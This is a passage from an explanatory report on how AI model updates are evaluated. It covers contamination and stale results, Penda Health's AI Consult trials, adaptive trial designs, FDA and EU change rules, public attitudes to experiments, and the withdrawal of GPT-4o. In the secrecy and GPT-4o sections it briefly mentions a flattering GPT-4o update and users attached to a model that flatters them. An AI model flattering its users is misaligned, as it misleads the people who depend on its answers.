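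The evidence is mixed on whether assigning groups rather than individuals changes the result. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* cites an analysis of 34 trials of depression care in which the effects were very similar under both methods. It also suggests that a trial can use both methods and compare the results to see how much contamination matters. Microsoft's experiment used both, but its estimates were so imprecise that only a very large difference would have been visible.

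A spillover like the one from code review exaggerates the benefit however many people take part in the test. Assigning teams is therefore most useful for tools that change how colleagues work together, and less useful for a chatbot that people mostly use alone. An operator also needs enough teams. With three on each version, there are only 20 ways to assign them, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance in 2 out of 20 cases. Hemming and Taljaard give eight groups as the minimum for a result below the usual 5% threshold, and recommend many more.

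### Results about models that have been replaced

A comparison group may last until the end of a test and still produce a result too late to be useful. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 published evaluations of language models. The newest model in each was a median of 474 days old when the evaluation appeared. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) finds that this delay has been growing in medicine. Of the evaluations from 2026 whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release. Peer review only partly explains this. Of the journal articles whose model had been superseded by publication, 80.6% reached the journal after the newer model was released.

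Operators don't have to wait for a journal to publish their results, but they replace models more often. OpenAI revised GPT-5.3 Instant twice in March 2026, 13 days apart. A one-week test of the first revision would have left six days to use the result, and a two-week test would have ended after the second was released.

METR's two trials show how much a result can change in a year. Returning developers went from an estimated 19% slower with AI to an estimated 18% faster, although wide intervals and missing tasks leave the true size of the change uncertain. The 26% gain found by Cui and colleagues likewise comes from the Copilot of 2022 and 2023, which completed lines of code, so it is weak evidence about agents that now write whole programs. Repeating such a trial for each new model would be expensive because researchers have to recruit new participants every time.

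Iacono argues that how long a finding lasts depends less on the model's age than on the kind of claim the study makes. Rankings, success rates and statements that AI can't do something may become outdated with the next release. Findings about trust, learning and how people organise their work often last longer. The Copilot trials fit this view. Their productivity estimate is dated, but they also found that 30% to 40% of developers with access never tried the tool, and that a comparison group may ask for access before the test ends. Both findings are still useful for planning a trial. Iacono presents this classification as an unvalidated proposal. Applying it also requires knowing which model a study used, and only 7 of the 40 studies Iacono examined identified the exact version.

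Results from several old models can also show a trend. Many of Merali's 13 models had successors by the time the study appeared, but comparing them still produced the estimate of 8% less time per year. Merali also found that models trained with more computing power produced better work on their own, while the quality of what people produced with their help stayed about the same. An operator might conclude that benchmark scores will exaggerate the benefit of its next model too, at least for tasks that people still do themselves.

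An operator that tests every update can add up the measured gains. If three successive updates raised the share of completed tasks by 2, 1 and 3 points, each with a margin of error of one point, the total gain is 6 points with a margin of error of about 1.7 points (√3). This works only if the users and their tasks stay similar and the benefits of earlier updates last. Adding gains this way would let an operator estimate several years of progress without asking anyone to go back to the oldest model, which METR's experience suggests many people would refuse to do.

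How useful an outdated result is therefore depends on which decisions are still open. A test that shows only that one revision beat another loses most of its value when a third replaces both. But if the test compared two training methods, two default settings or two system prompt instructions, the operator will face the same choice with the next model, and the old result gives a reasonable first guess.

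## Evidence for clinical tools that keep being updated

Outdated results are a bigger problem for medical tools than for most others, because doctors expect trials before they rely on a tool and a worse version can harm patients. Some of the best evidence comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Researchers studied its tool AI Consult twice in 2025. Clinicians who had the tool made fewer errors in the first study, but their patients did not do measurably better in the second.

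### Two studies of AI Consult

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has less training than a doctor. AI Consult runs in the background during the visit and uses a language model to check each section of the notes, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, when the officer finishes it. A green mark means the model found no problem, and a yellow one offers optional advice. A red warning interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but may still disregard it.

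*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits in 15 clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda described the project as quality improvement, but it randomly chose half of the clinicians in each clinic to get the tool. Some left before the start, so 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. 108 doctors who didn't know about the tool rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The table shows how much less often clinicians with the tool made errors.

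| Type of error | First month | 1 March to 18 April |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | −16.7% | −31.8% |
| Choosing tests | −13.8% | −10.3% |
| Diagnosis | −6.4% | −16.0% |
| Treatment | −4.3% | −12.7% |

In the study's main period, which began on 1 March, AI Consult prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. OpenAI, which makes the model behind the tool, funded the study and helped to analyse it.

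The second study was a formal trial with patients' health as its main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. Each officer stayed in one group, because an officer who switched would still apply what they had learned from the tool when working without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

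Researchers phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. A case counted as a treatment failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Doctors who didn't know which officers had the tool judged each case. They found treatment failures in 102 of 4,693 patients whose officers had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose officers didn't (2.0%).

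In these raw figures, failure was slightly more common with the tool. After adjusting for clinic and officer, however, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with it. The confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the difference could be due to chance.

The direction probably changed because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. In one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. In another, the numbers were 90 and 585. This kind of imbalance can reverse a result. In an invented example with two clinics, the tool prevents a fifth of the failures in each, but most of the officers who have it work at the clinic with sicker patients.

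| Clinic | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both together | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

This is another case of Simpson's paradox. Penda reduced the risk in the first study by dividing the clinicians within each clinic.

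### How errors can fall while outcomes stay the same

Most errors in primary care don't lead to a treatment failure. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Yet only about 2% of patients in the later trial had a treatment failure.

Suppose that an error raises a patient's chance of failure by k. If the tool lowers the share of visits with an error by Δe, the failure rate falls by

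k × Δe.

Even if treatment errors caused every failure, k would be only 2.0/57 ≈ 3.5%. The tool lowered the error rate by 7.2 percentage points, so at that value of k it would lower the failure rate by about 0.035 × 7.2 = 0.25 points, from 2.0% to 1.75%. The real effect is probably smaller, because some patients get worse whatever treatment they receive. It could be larger if the tool mainly prevents the most dangerous errors.

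Some of the improvement may also have been in the notes rather than the care. The raters in the first study saw only the clinicians' notes, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. If a clinician asked a question but didn't record it, a rater might count that as an error. In the second study, doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and again gave better ratings to notes, diagnoses and treatment plans from officers with the tool. But there was no significant difference in more specific decisions, such as whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics. That comparison covered only 315 patients, so it could easily have missed a real improvement.

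Officers also ignored much of the advice. In the second study, the reviewers judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

A measure based on return visits can make better care look worse. Korom and colleagues found that 12.3% of patients who had received only appropriate medicines went elsewhere for more care, compared with 7.9% of those given inappropriate ones. They suggest that patients sought more care when they didn't get the medicines they felt they needed. If a tool leads officers to refuse unnecessary antibiotics, more patients may come back still feeling ill.

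The officers without the tool may also have benefited from it. The trial began four days after the first study ended, in mostly the same clinics. During the first study, clinicians with AI Consult learned to avoid common mistakes before it warned them, and the share of their visits that started with a red warning fell from 45% to 35%. Any of them who then worked without the tool would have kept that knowledge, narrowing the difference between the groups. Officers in the same clinic could also discuss cases with each other.

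### What the trial could detect

Agweyu and colleagues calculated that the trial needed 9,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. The rule of thumb n ≈ 16σ²/δ² gives a similar number after multiplying by 1.5, because patients of the same officer resemble each other, and allowing for 10% of patients dropping out. The table uses the rule to estimate how many patients a trial would need to detect smaller effects.

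| Failure rate with the tool, if it is 2.0% without | Patients needed in both groups together |
|---|---|
| 1.0% | 7,900 |
| 1.5% | 37,000 |
| 1.75% | 157,000 |
| 1.9% | 1 million |

The trial was therefore far too small to detect a fall to 1.75%, the figure from the calculation above. An update to the tool would usually change outcomes less than introducing the tool did. If an update lowered the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.9%, a trial would need about two and a half years of visits at Penda to detect the change reliably.

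Even so, the tool is unlikely to have made treatment failure much more common, because the trial's adjusted results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial provides less evidence about rare harm. Six patients died and 27 went into hospital, and an independent review attributed none of these events to the tool. But by the 3/n formula, the tool could cause serious harm to as many as one patient in 1,560, even if the reviewers would have recognised every case. Detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital stays would have required more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

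### Thirteen months from the first patient to acceptance

The trial tested GPT-4o. Nature Medicine received the paper on 16 December 2025, five months after the last patient enrolled, and accepted it on 2 June 2026, more than 13 months after the first patient enrolled. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and then GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 followed five weeks later.

GPT-4o was no longer the strongest option even during the trial. When Korom and colleagues wrote up the first study in 2025, they described o3 as OpenAI's most capable model for health. Penda had chosen GPT-4o partly for its speed, because advice is hard to act on if it arrives after the officer has spoken to the patient. A newer model with better medical knowledge could therefore make the tool less useful if it replied more slowly.

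Agweyu and colleagues identify the model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but they began enrolling patients in April. The model may therefore have changed during the trial, which would make the result an average over two versions. They describe their findings as a benchmark for a particular time rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

AI Consult uses a general model with written instructions, so Penda can easily switch to another model. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the tool was outside its remit. Penda would therefore have to decide for itself how much evidence to require before adopting a new model.

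### Dynamic deployment

Some researchers think that medical trials should let the tool change. In the usual approach, developers train a model, fix its weights and then put it into use. Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, consider this a poor fit for language models, which can keep learning from their users. Under their proposal, dynamic deployment, a hospital would continuously do three things:

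1. Staff collect evidence on how the tool is doing, such as readmissions to hospital, time spent on each note, experts' reviews of its answers and results of A/B tests.
2. They respond by retraining the model, replacing it, rewriting its system prompt, changing the screen or training the people who use it.
3. They check whether the results improve, and continue to adjust the tool.

The hospital would judge the model, the software and the staff as one system, mainly by what happens to patients. Rosenthal and colleagues don't think the hospital always needs to know which part caused a change. They compare their proposal to early drug trials in which a statistical model uses each patient's results to decide how to assign the next ones. The comparison is imperfect because the drug in such a trial stays the same, while under dynamic deployment the first and last patients may receive advice from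 very different tools.

The first Penda study came close to this design. During the first month, Penda rewrote the tool's instructions to reduce unnecessary warnings and made the tool faster. In the main period, Penda coached clinicians and told them how often they left red warnings unresolved. At first, clinicians with the tool left a red warning unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same share as clinicians without it, for whom the tool ran in the background without showing its warnings. The share among clinicians with the tool later fell to 20%.

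Penda kept a randomised comparison group throughout, so Korom and colleagues could estimate the changing system's overall effect, but not how much of the later improvement came from the new instructions, the faster replies, the coaching or practice.

Rosenthal and colleagues say that hospitals could also use dynamic deployment without a comparison group. Hospitals could then see from monitoring that patients were doing worse, but not whether an update was the cause. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between monitoring a model's accuracy, monitoring patients' outcomes, and measuring the model's effect on those outcomes. A model can stay accurate but stop helping patients because staff begin to ignore its alerts. It can also become less accurate without harming anyone if staff notice its mistakes and overrule it.

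Fosset and colleagues also describe how retraining can make a successful model underestimate risk. Suppose that 40% of a group of patients would die of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but alerts lead doctors to treat them earlier and only 15% die. A model retrained on these records may estimate such patients' risk at 15% and stop raising alerts for them. Records from patients treated without alerts would correct this, but hospitals may not want to withhold alerts that save lives.

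Rosenthal and colleagues accept that continual learning may be too risky for surgical robots or for systems that act without human supervision. Hospitals also can't retrain many leading models, because the companies that own them don't allow it.

### Adaptive platform trials

An adaptive platform trial tests several treatments under one set of rules, and researchers can add or remove treatments while it runs. In *Adaptive platform trials*, Ferreyro, Patino and Ferreira (2026) give the example of a doctor with three questions about patients in intensive care. Answering them in separate trials would take several years, duplicate infrastructure and make the trials compete for the same patients.

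Fosset and colleagues propose using this design for AI, with each new model version as an arm, which is a group of patients who receive the same treatment. It could work as follows:

1. Researchers write a master protocol that sets the outcomes, the size of the groups and the rules for adding or removing a version.
2. They randomly assign patients to the current version or to care without the tool.
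3. When a new version has passed its tests and run unseen in the background for a while, they add it as another arm.
4. At planned intervals they check the results, remove versions that are harmful or out of date, and may assign more patients to those doing well.

A platform trial can compare several new versions of a tool with the same comparison group. Testing three new versions against the old one then takes four groups of patients, instead of the six needed for separate trials. With 4,000 patients in each group, that is 16,000 patients instead of 24,000. Researchers also avoid designing and setting up a new trial for every version.

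Because a platform trial assigns patients at random, it can show whether one version did better than another that ran at the same time. Comparisons with earlier patients are less reliable because background conditions change over time. If a new version joins in July, researchers should compare its patients only with others who enrolled from July onwards, or adjust for enrolment date. They also can't directly compare it with a version they removed before July.

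A platform trial would also need many patients. At Penda, detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.9% would take about a million. Researchers could need fewer if they measured a more common outcome, such as errors identified by doctors who rate the visits. If about half of visits contain a treatment error, detecting a 5% relative reduction in errors would take roughly 19,000 rated visits, using the same multiplier of 1.5. The result would show which version led to better decisions, but it might not show which made patients healthier.

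Even 19,000 ratings are a lot of work for doctors, but language models could do some of the rating. Korom and colleagues found that two of OpenAI's models agreed with doctors about treatment at least as well as the doctors agreed with each other. But by the models' ratings, AI Consult had reduced treatment errors by 19.1% and 21.5%, compared with 12.7% by the doctors' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that the models may give better ratings to notes that clinicians have already revised in response to a language model's feedback. A platform trial that relied on such ratings could select versions for producing notes that another model rates highly.

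Some adaptive platform trials have no comparison group. *Adapting and Evaluating an AI-Based Chatbot Through Patient and Stakeholder Engagement* sets out a master protocol for one such trial of MARVIN, a family of chatbots for people with different health conditions. Each chatbot serves its own group of patients. Researchers can learn from this design whether patients find the chatbots usable, but not whether the chatbots improve their health.

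Fosset and colleagues don't recommend a trial for every update. In their scheme, a team that includes clinicians, engineers and statisticians sets limits in advance and decides what to do when monitoring detects a problem:

- If the model has become slightly less accurate, within those limits, and there is no sign of harm, monitoring continues.
- If patients may be affected, the hospital runs a trial that measures both accuracy and health, for example by introducing the corrected version in different units in random order.
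- If the model fails badly, or doctors change the definition of the disease it predicts, the hospital stops using it until a full trial has shown that it works.

In one example of the updating process, a sepsis model becomes unreliable for patients aged 70 or over. The hospital turns off its alerts for those patients only, adjusts the model, runs it for seven days without displaying its predictions, and then turns the alerts back on. This limits the harm, but the seven-day test can show only that the predictions are accurate again, not that the alerts save lives. The scheme is for models that produce risk scores. Fosset and colleagues consider it necessary but not sufficient for language models, whose answers to the same question can vary.

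### Change control plans in the United States

In the United States, the maker of a medical device can get some future updates authorised before it has made them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a predetermined change control plan together with the device itself. According to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024), the agency released its first final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. The current version, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. A plan has three parts:

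- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the maker intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and introduce them. The FDA divides it into managing data, retraining, evaluating performance and delivering the update. In slides on a related draft for all devices, the FDA adds that the maker sets the criteria for passing the tests in advance.
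- The impact assessment considers the effects of the changes, including their benefits and risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the maker can release the updates the plan covers without a new application for each, according to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. StarFish Medical, a medical device developer, notes that the maker must follow the protocol and use the device's labelling to tell users about the changes. A change outside the plan generally needs a new application.

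For example, the maker of a program that finds fractures on X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The protocol might require the retrained version to find at least 92% of fractures in a fixed set of images and to perform no more than one percentage point worse than before in any age group. A version that finds 93% and meets the other condition could go to every hospital immediately. A version that also looks for tumours would need a new review.

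A change control plan therefore allows a full release, but only after tests that the regulator has already examined. Those tests usually measure the new version's accuracy, and AI Consult's results suggest that better decisions may have little measurable effect on patients. None of the plan's three parts requires a comparison group after release, although a maker could include a randomised rollout in its protocol.

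Fosset and colleagues report that the FDA also expects continuous monitoring where the device is in use. In their own example plan, staff check the model's accuracy every week and use preset limits to decide when to pause it or roll it back. These checks would work well for the fracture program if hospitals later confirmed each diagnosis, but they would not show whether patients recovered sooner because of an update.

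Plans are harder to write for tools built on another company's language model, because the maker of the tool may not know what the next version will change. The FDA raised this problem in a discussion paper on generative AI, which it announced on 18 August 2026 as a request for feedback (FDA, 2026). According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency asks how to control changes made by the developer of the underlying model, and how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others.

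The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Medical tools would then be released more like chatbots, and patients would depend more on monitoring.

The paper has not changed the rules. It consists largely of 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). By November it had received more than 500 comments, which gave widely differing advice (RAPS, *GenAI*). Other countries may adopt similar plans, since an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for them (RAPS, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

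### The European rule on substantial modification

The European Union's AI Act also gives makers a reason to plan updates in advance. Medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale generally count as high-risk under the Act. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the maker specified and documented at the original assessment don't count as substantial. As passed in 2024, the Act applies these duties to medical devices only from August 2027.

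According to *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Shanmugam, Rajendran and colleagues, 2026), the EU's separate law on medical devices already requires makers to monitor their devices continuously after release. Routine retraining on new data fits both the American and the European approach, because the maker can describe it and set the tests years ahead. Replacing GPT-4o with a model that did not exist when the maker wrote its plan is much harder to cover this way.

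## Consent, and how people judge experiments

Operators seldom ask users for permission before changing a model, whether for everyone or for a random group of users. Yet many people object to a random test of two options when they would accept giving either option to everybody. An operator that fears such objections may skip a test that would have protected its users, or run it without telling them.

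### Accepting either policy but not the comparison

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first, 413 people read about a hospital director who wanted to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of standard safety precautions. Some read that the director had the precautions printed on every doctor's badge, others that the director put up a poster in every treatment room, and the rest that the director assigned patients at random to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster. Participants rated the decision they had read about from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). The average rating was 3.93 for the badges, 4.35 for the posters and 2.74 for the random test.

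None of the descriptions mentioned consent. In four experiments where Meyer and colleagues analysed people's written reasons, 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made this complaint, although nobody had asked those patients either.

People might have objected because they thought one reminder was better. Meyer and colleagues therefore described a doctor choosing between two approved blood pressure drugs, named only A and B. Participants still rated testing the drugs against each other 0.96 standard deviations lower than prescribing one drug to everyone. In another version, patients at a walk-in clinic saw whichever doctor was free, and different doctors prescribed different drugs, so chance already decided who got which drug. The gap shrank to 0.64 standard deviations. Healthcare workers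 reacted much as other people did.

About one participant in ten believed that experts already knew, or should know, what worked. This makes announcing a test awkward for an operator, because it means admitting that the operator isn't sure its new model is better.

### Whether people dislike only the worst condition

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn's *Critical condition* reached the opposite conclusion. In six studies, people who accepted every policy in a company's experiment also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. People who rejected one of the policies also rejected the experiment, but less strongly than they rejected the policy. In Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?*, Simonsohn gives the example of an employer that wants its staff to exercise. People accept a test of paying staff to go to the gym but not a test of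 fining those who don't go, because they object to the fine.

The same three researchers criticised Meyer and colleagues' analysis in *Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019). They imagine a choice between a dessert with milk and one with peanuts. If 30% of people can't have milk and a different 30% can't have peanuts, each dessert is a problem for 30%, but handing them out at random is a problem for 60%, even though nobody in the example dislikes experiments.

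Meyer and colleagues' figures for seven of their nine scenarios fit this explanation. The table adds the share of people who objected to one policy to the share who objected to the other. If nobody objected to both, the sum is the share who had a reason to object to the test.

| Scenario | Objected to policy A | Objected to policy B | Sum | Objected to the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 24.3% | 21.2% |
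| Driverless cars | 11.5% | 19.0% | 30.5% | 28.0% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 38.8% | 36.8% |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 19.3% | 16.7% |
| Reducing poverty | 24.0% | 10.7% | 34.7% | 35.0% |
| Teachers' wellbeing | 12.1% | 27.8% | 39.9% | 31.7% |
| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 39.5% | 21.9% |

However, some people probably objected to both policies, so the sums are too high. To allow for this, Dietvorst and colleagues paired ratings of A and B from different people, using a correlation measured in 99 new participants. The average rating was 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the less popular policy in each pair, so the researchers found no dislike of experiments as such.

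That left the hospital and drug scenarios, which Dietvorst and colleagues considered unfair because only the people who read about the test learned that the hospital director had two life-saving reminders and was withholding one from each patient. A typical test of a model update reveals nothing of this kind, because everyone already knows the old version exists.

### What later studies found

To settle the dispute, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, had 1,955 people rate both policies and the test. This let them compare each person's rating of the test with the lower of that person's two policy ratings.

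| Scenario | Average rating of the less-liked policy | Average rating of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital reminders | 3.63 | 3.33 |
| Blood pressure drugs | 3.86 | 3.47 |
| Genetic testing | 3.65 | 3.17 |
| Retirement plans | 3.77 | 3.36 |
| Driverless cars | 3.31 | 3.62 |

In four of the five scenarios, people rated the test below even the policy they liked less. Across all five, 24% objected to the test but to neither policy. 44% ranked the test as the worst of the three options, but 37% ranked it as the best.

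Whether studies find a dislike of experiments depends on how researchers describe the choice. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* reports on seven studies by Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis, who found this dislike only when they repeated one of the original studies exactly. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the other six studies changed so many details at once that nobody can tell which ones mattered.

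Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 other people during the COVID-19 pandemic for *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% rated a randomised test of two options below both options, and 6% to 35% rated it above both. People minded least when the test compared new drugs or vaccination plans for COVID-19, perhaps because experts clearly didn't know the answer yet.

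People are also more willing to run experiments than their moral judgements suggest. In *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025) asked Germans about two ways of encouraging poor households to replace old refrigerators. Only 39% considered a random test the most moral option, but 61% said they would choose it. When another group's choices could decide what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the test. These participants were more like an operator than its users, because they were experimenting on others and had a reason to want good data, since they could later earn money by predicting the results. In *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?*, Dur, Non and colleagues (2023) surveyed a representative sample of Dutch voters and also found strong support for policy experiments, especially among people without a firm opinion on the policy.

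None of these studies covered chatbot updates. They suggest that most people would tolerate a test of two acceptable versions, but that a sizeable minority would object simply because it is a test. An operator can avoid many objections by testing only versions it could defend giving to everyone.

### Facebook's study of emotional contagion

The best-known protest against a company's experiment was about a change that many people would have disliked in any form. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people to find out whether emotions spread between friends. It hid some of their friends' positive posts from one group and some of their friends' negative posts from another. For comparison groups, it hid a similar number of posts at random. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly fewer positive words themselves, about one fewer in every thousand words.

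Facebook's Adam Kramer and two researchers from Cornell University published the results in June 2014. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics mainly objected that users had agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms and that there had been no meaningful outside ethics review. The journal's editor, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014) that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules for research on people. But he was concerned that the company might not have fully respected the principles of getting informed consent and letting people opt out.

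Simonsohn thinks users objected to what Facebook did to their feeds, and would have objected even more if it had done so to everyone. That may be true of users who knew about the change. But Facebook constantly adjusted how it chose which posts people saw, and most such changes got much less attention. Users heard about this one because researchers published it more than two years later. Other companies could conclude that it is safer to keep their tests quiet, a danger Meyer and colleagues also point out.

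### Why a full release is also an experiment

An operator that gives everyone a model whose effects it doesn't know is also experimenting on its users, but without a comparison group. The argument for treating a random test as no worse than a full release is that, if the operator doesn't know which version is better and may give either one to any user without asking, the test only gives each user a version they could have been given anyway.

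A test can also lower the risk. If one update in ten is bad, a full release gives every user a 10% chance of getting a bad version. Testing on a random half first cuts that chance to 5%, if the test detects bad updates and the operator then withdraws them.

One remaining difference is secrecy. After a full release, users can compare their experiences, as they did when the flattering GPT-4o update reached everyone. People in a secret test can't tell whether a strange reply comes from a new version or from chance. But a full release can be quiet too. OpenAI cut GPT-5.2's thinking time in January 2026 and explained the cut in an entry dated 4 February. An operator can remove most of the secrecy from a test by announcing the test and its purpose. It can still withhold who has which version, because knowing this could influence users' ratings.

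Unequal treatment is a stronger objection. Two subscribers may pay the same price for tools of different quality, perhaps in the week of an exam. Random assignment at least gives them equal odds, whereas a release that starts with the most expensive plan favours people who pay more. The objection becomes decisive when the operator already has good evidence that one version is worse. Meyer and colleagues accept that many ethicists would condemn a trial that gives patients a treatment known to be inferior. By the same reasoning, an operator shouldn't withhold a fix for a proven bug from half its users just to measure how much the fix helps.

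The purpose of a test also matters, though explaining it may not reassure people. Meyer and colleagues told some participants that the director would later give all patients whichever reminder saved more lives, and these participants rated the test almost the same as those who were not told. Users have better reason to object if an operator is looking for the version that makes them spend the most time with a chatbot, but they would have the same reason to object to a full release with that aim.

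The weakest step in the argument is the second, that an operator may give users either version without asking. Many ChatGPT users rejected this assumption in August 2025.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI began to replace ChatGPT's existing models, including GPT-4o, with GPT-5. *What Can We Learn From the Messy ChatGPT-5 Rollout?* (Navarre, 2025) criticised the company for not letting users keep the version they preferred. Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch. After users protested, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

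*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. In 27% of them, people expressed an attachment to the model, for example as a companion. Others had spent a long time learning its quirks and building their work around it, and lost the benefit of that effort without warning. Many objected to losing the choice of which model to use, and one compared OpenAI to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away".

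OpenAI (2026) explained on 29 January that it had brought GPT-4o back partly because some subscribers needed more time to move their work. It removed the model from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. Business and education customers could use it in their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. But that is 100,000 people for every 100 million users, and people on the free plan couldn't choose it.

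Some users were still campaigning for GPT-4o eight months after OpenAI withdrew it. QbitAI's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes a proposal that OpenAI publish the weights of retired models so that others could run them. Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that users also protested in November 2026 when OpenAI set a date for retiring GPT-5.6, and that some considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior.

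OpenAI could have withdrawn GPT-4o from a random 1% of users first and seen how many of them complained or cancelled their subscriptions while the other 99% kept the model. Those users might have been even angrier at losing it by chance than if everyone had lost it. The test also wouldn't have shown whether keeping GPT-4o was good for the people most attached to it, since users may want to keep a model because it flatters them or because they depend on it.

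An operator can let users choose a version and still run a randomised comparison. It could assign each user a default version at random, let anyone switch, and compare users by the default they were given. The comparison would be weaker if many users switched.

### What OpenAI tells users

OpenAI now gives notice before it retires some models. In May 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT after 30 days and o3 after 90. Companies and universities can turn on some older models for a limited period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models.

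OpenAI tells users much less about its tests. Its notes on thinking time explain what the company decided and mention experiments, but don't give the number of users, the length of the tests or the outcomes. Users can't tell from the notes whether they took part. People in A/B tests on social media also rarely find out about the test, and they don't give consent, according to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*.

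### Volunteers and chance assignment

Navarre recommends letting users opt in to new versions in stages. This solves the problem of consent, but volunteers differ from other users. Meyer and colleagues point out that people who dislike experiments are less likely to join one and more likely to drop out, while those who join may be especially enthusiastic about research.

Suppose that a tenth of a chatbot's users volunteer for a new version. It helps these volunteers, who are skilled users, but slightly hinders everyone else. The table shows the share of tasks that each group would complete with each version.

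| | Volunteers (10% of users) | Everyone else (90%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 80% | 70% | 71% |
| New version | 84% | 69% | 70.5% |

If the operator gives the new version to all the volunteers and compares them with everyone else, it sees success rates of 84% and 70% and credits the update with a gain of 14 percentage points. If it gives the new version to a random half of the volunteers, it finds the correct effect for volunteers, a gain of four points. Only a randomised test on all users would show that releasing the update to everyone would lower the success rate by half a point.

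Letting people opt out distorts the result much less if few do so. Suppose 5% of users leave a test and the update helps the rest by two points. Even if it would harm those who left by ten points, the average effect on all users would still be positive, at 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.4 points. The operator would have to announce the test clearly enough for people to be able to opt out. It would also have to tell them that opting out only postpones the update, unless it is willing to keep the old version running.

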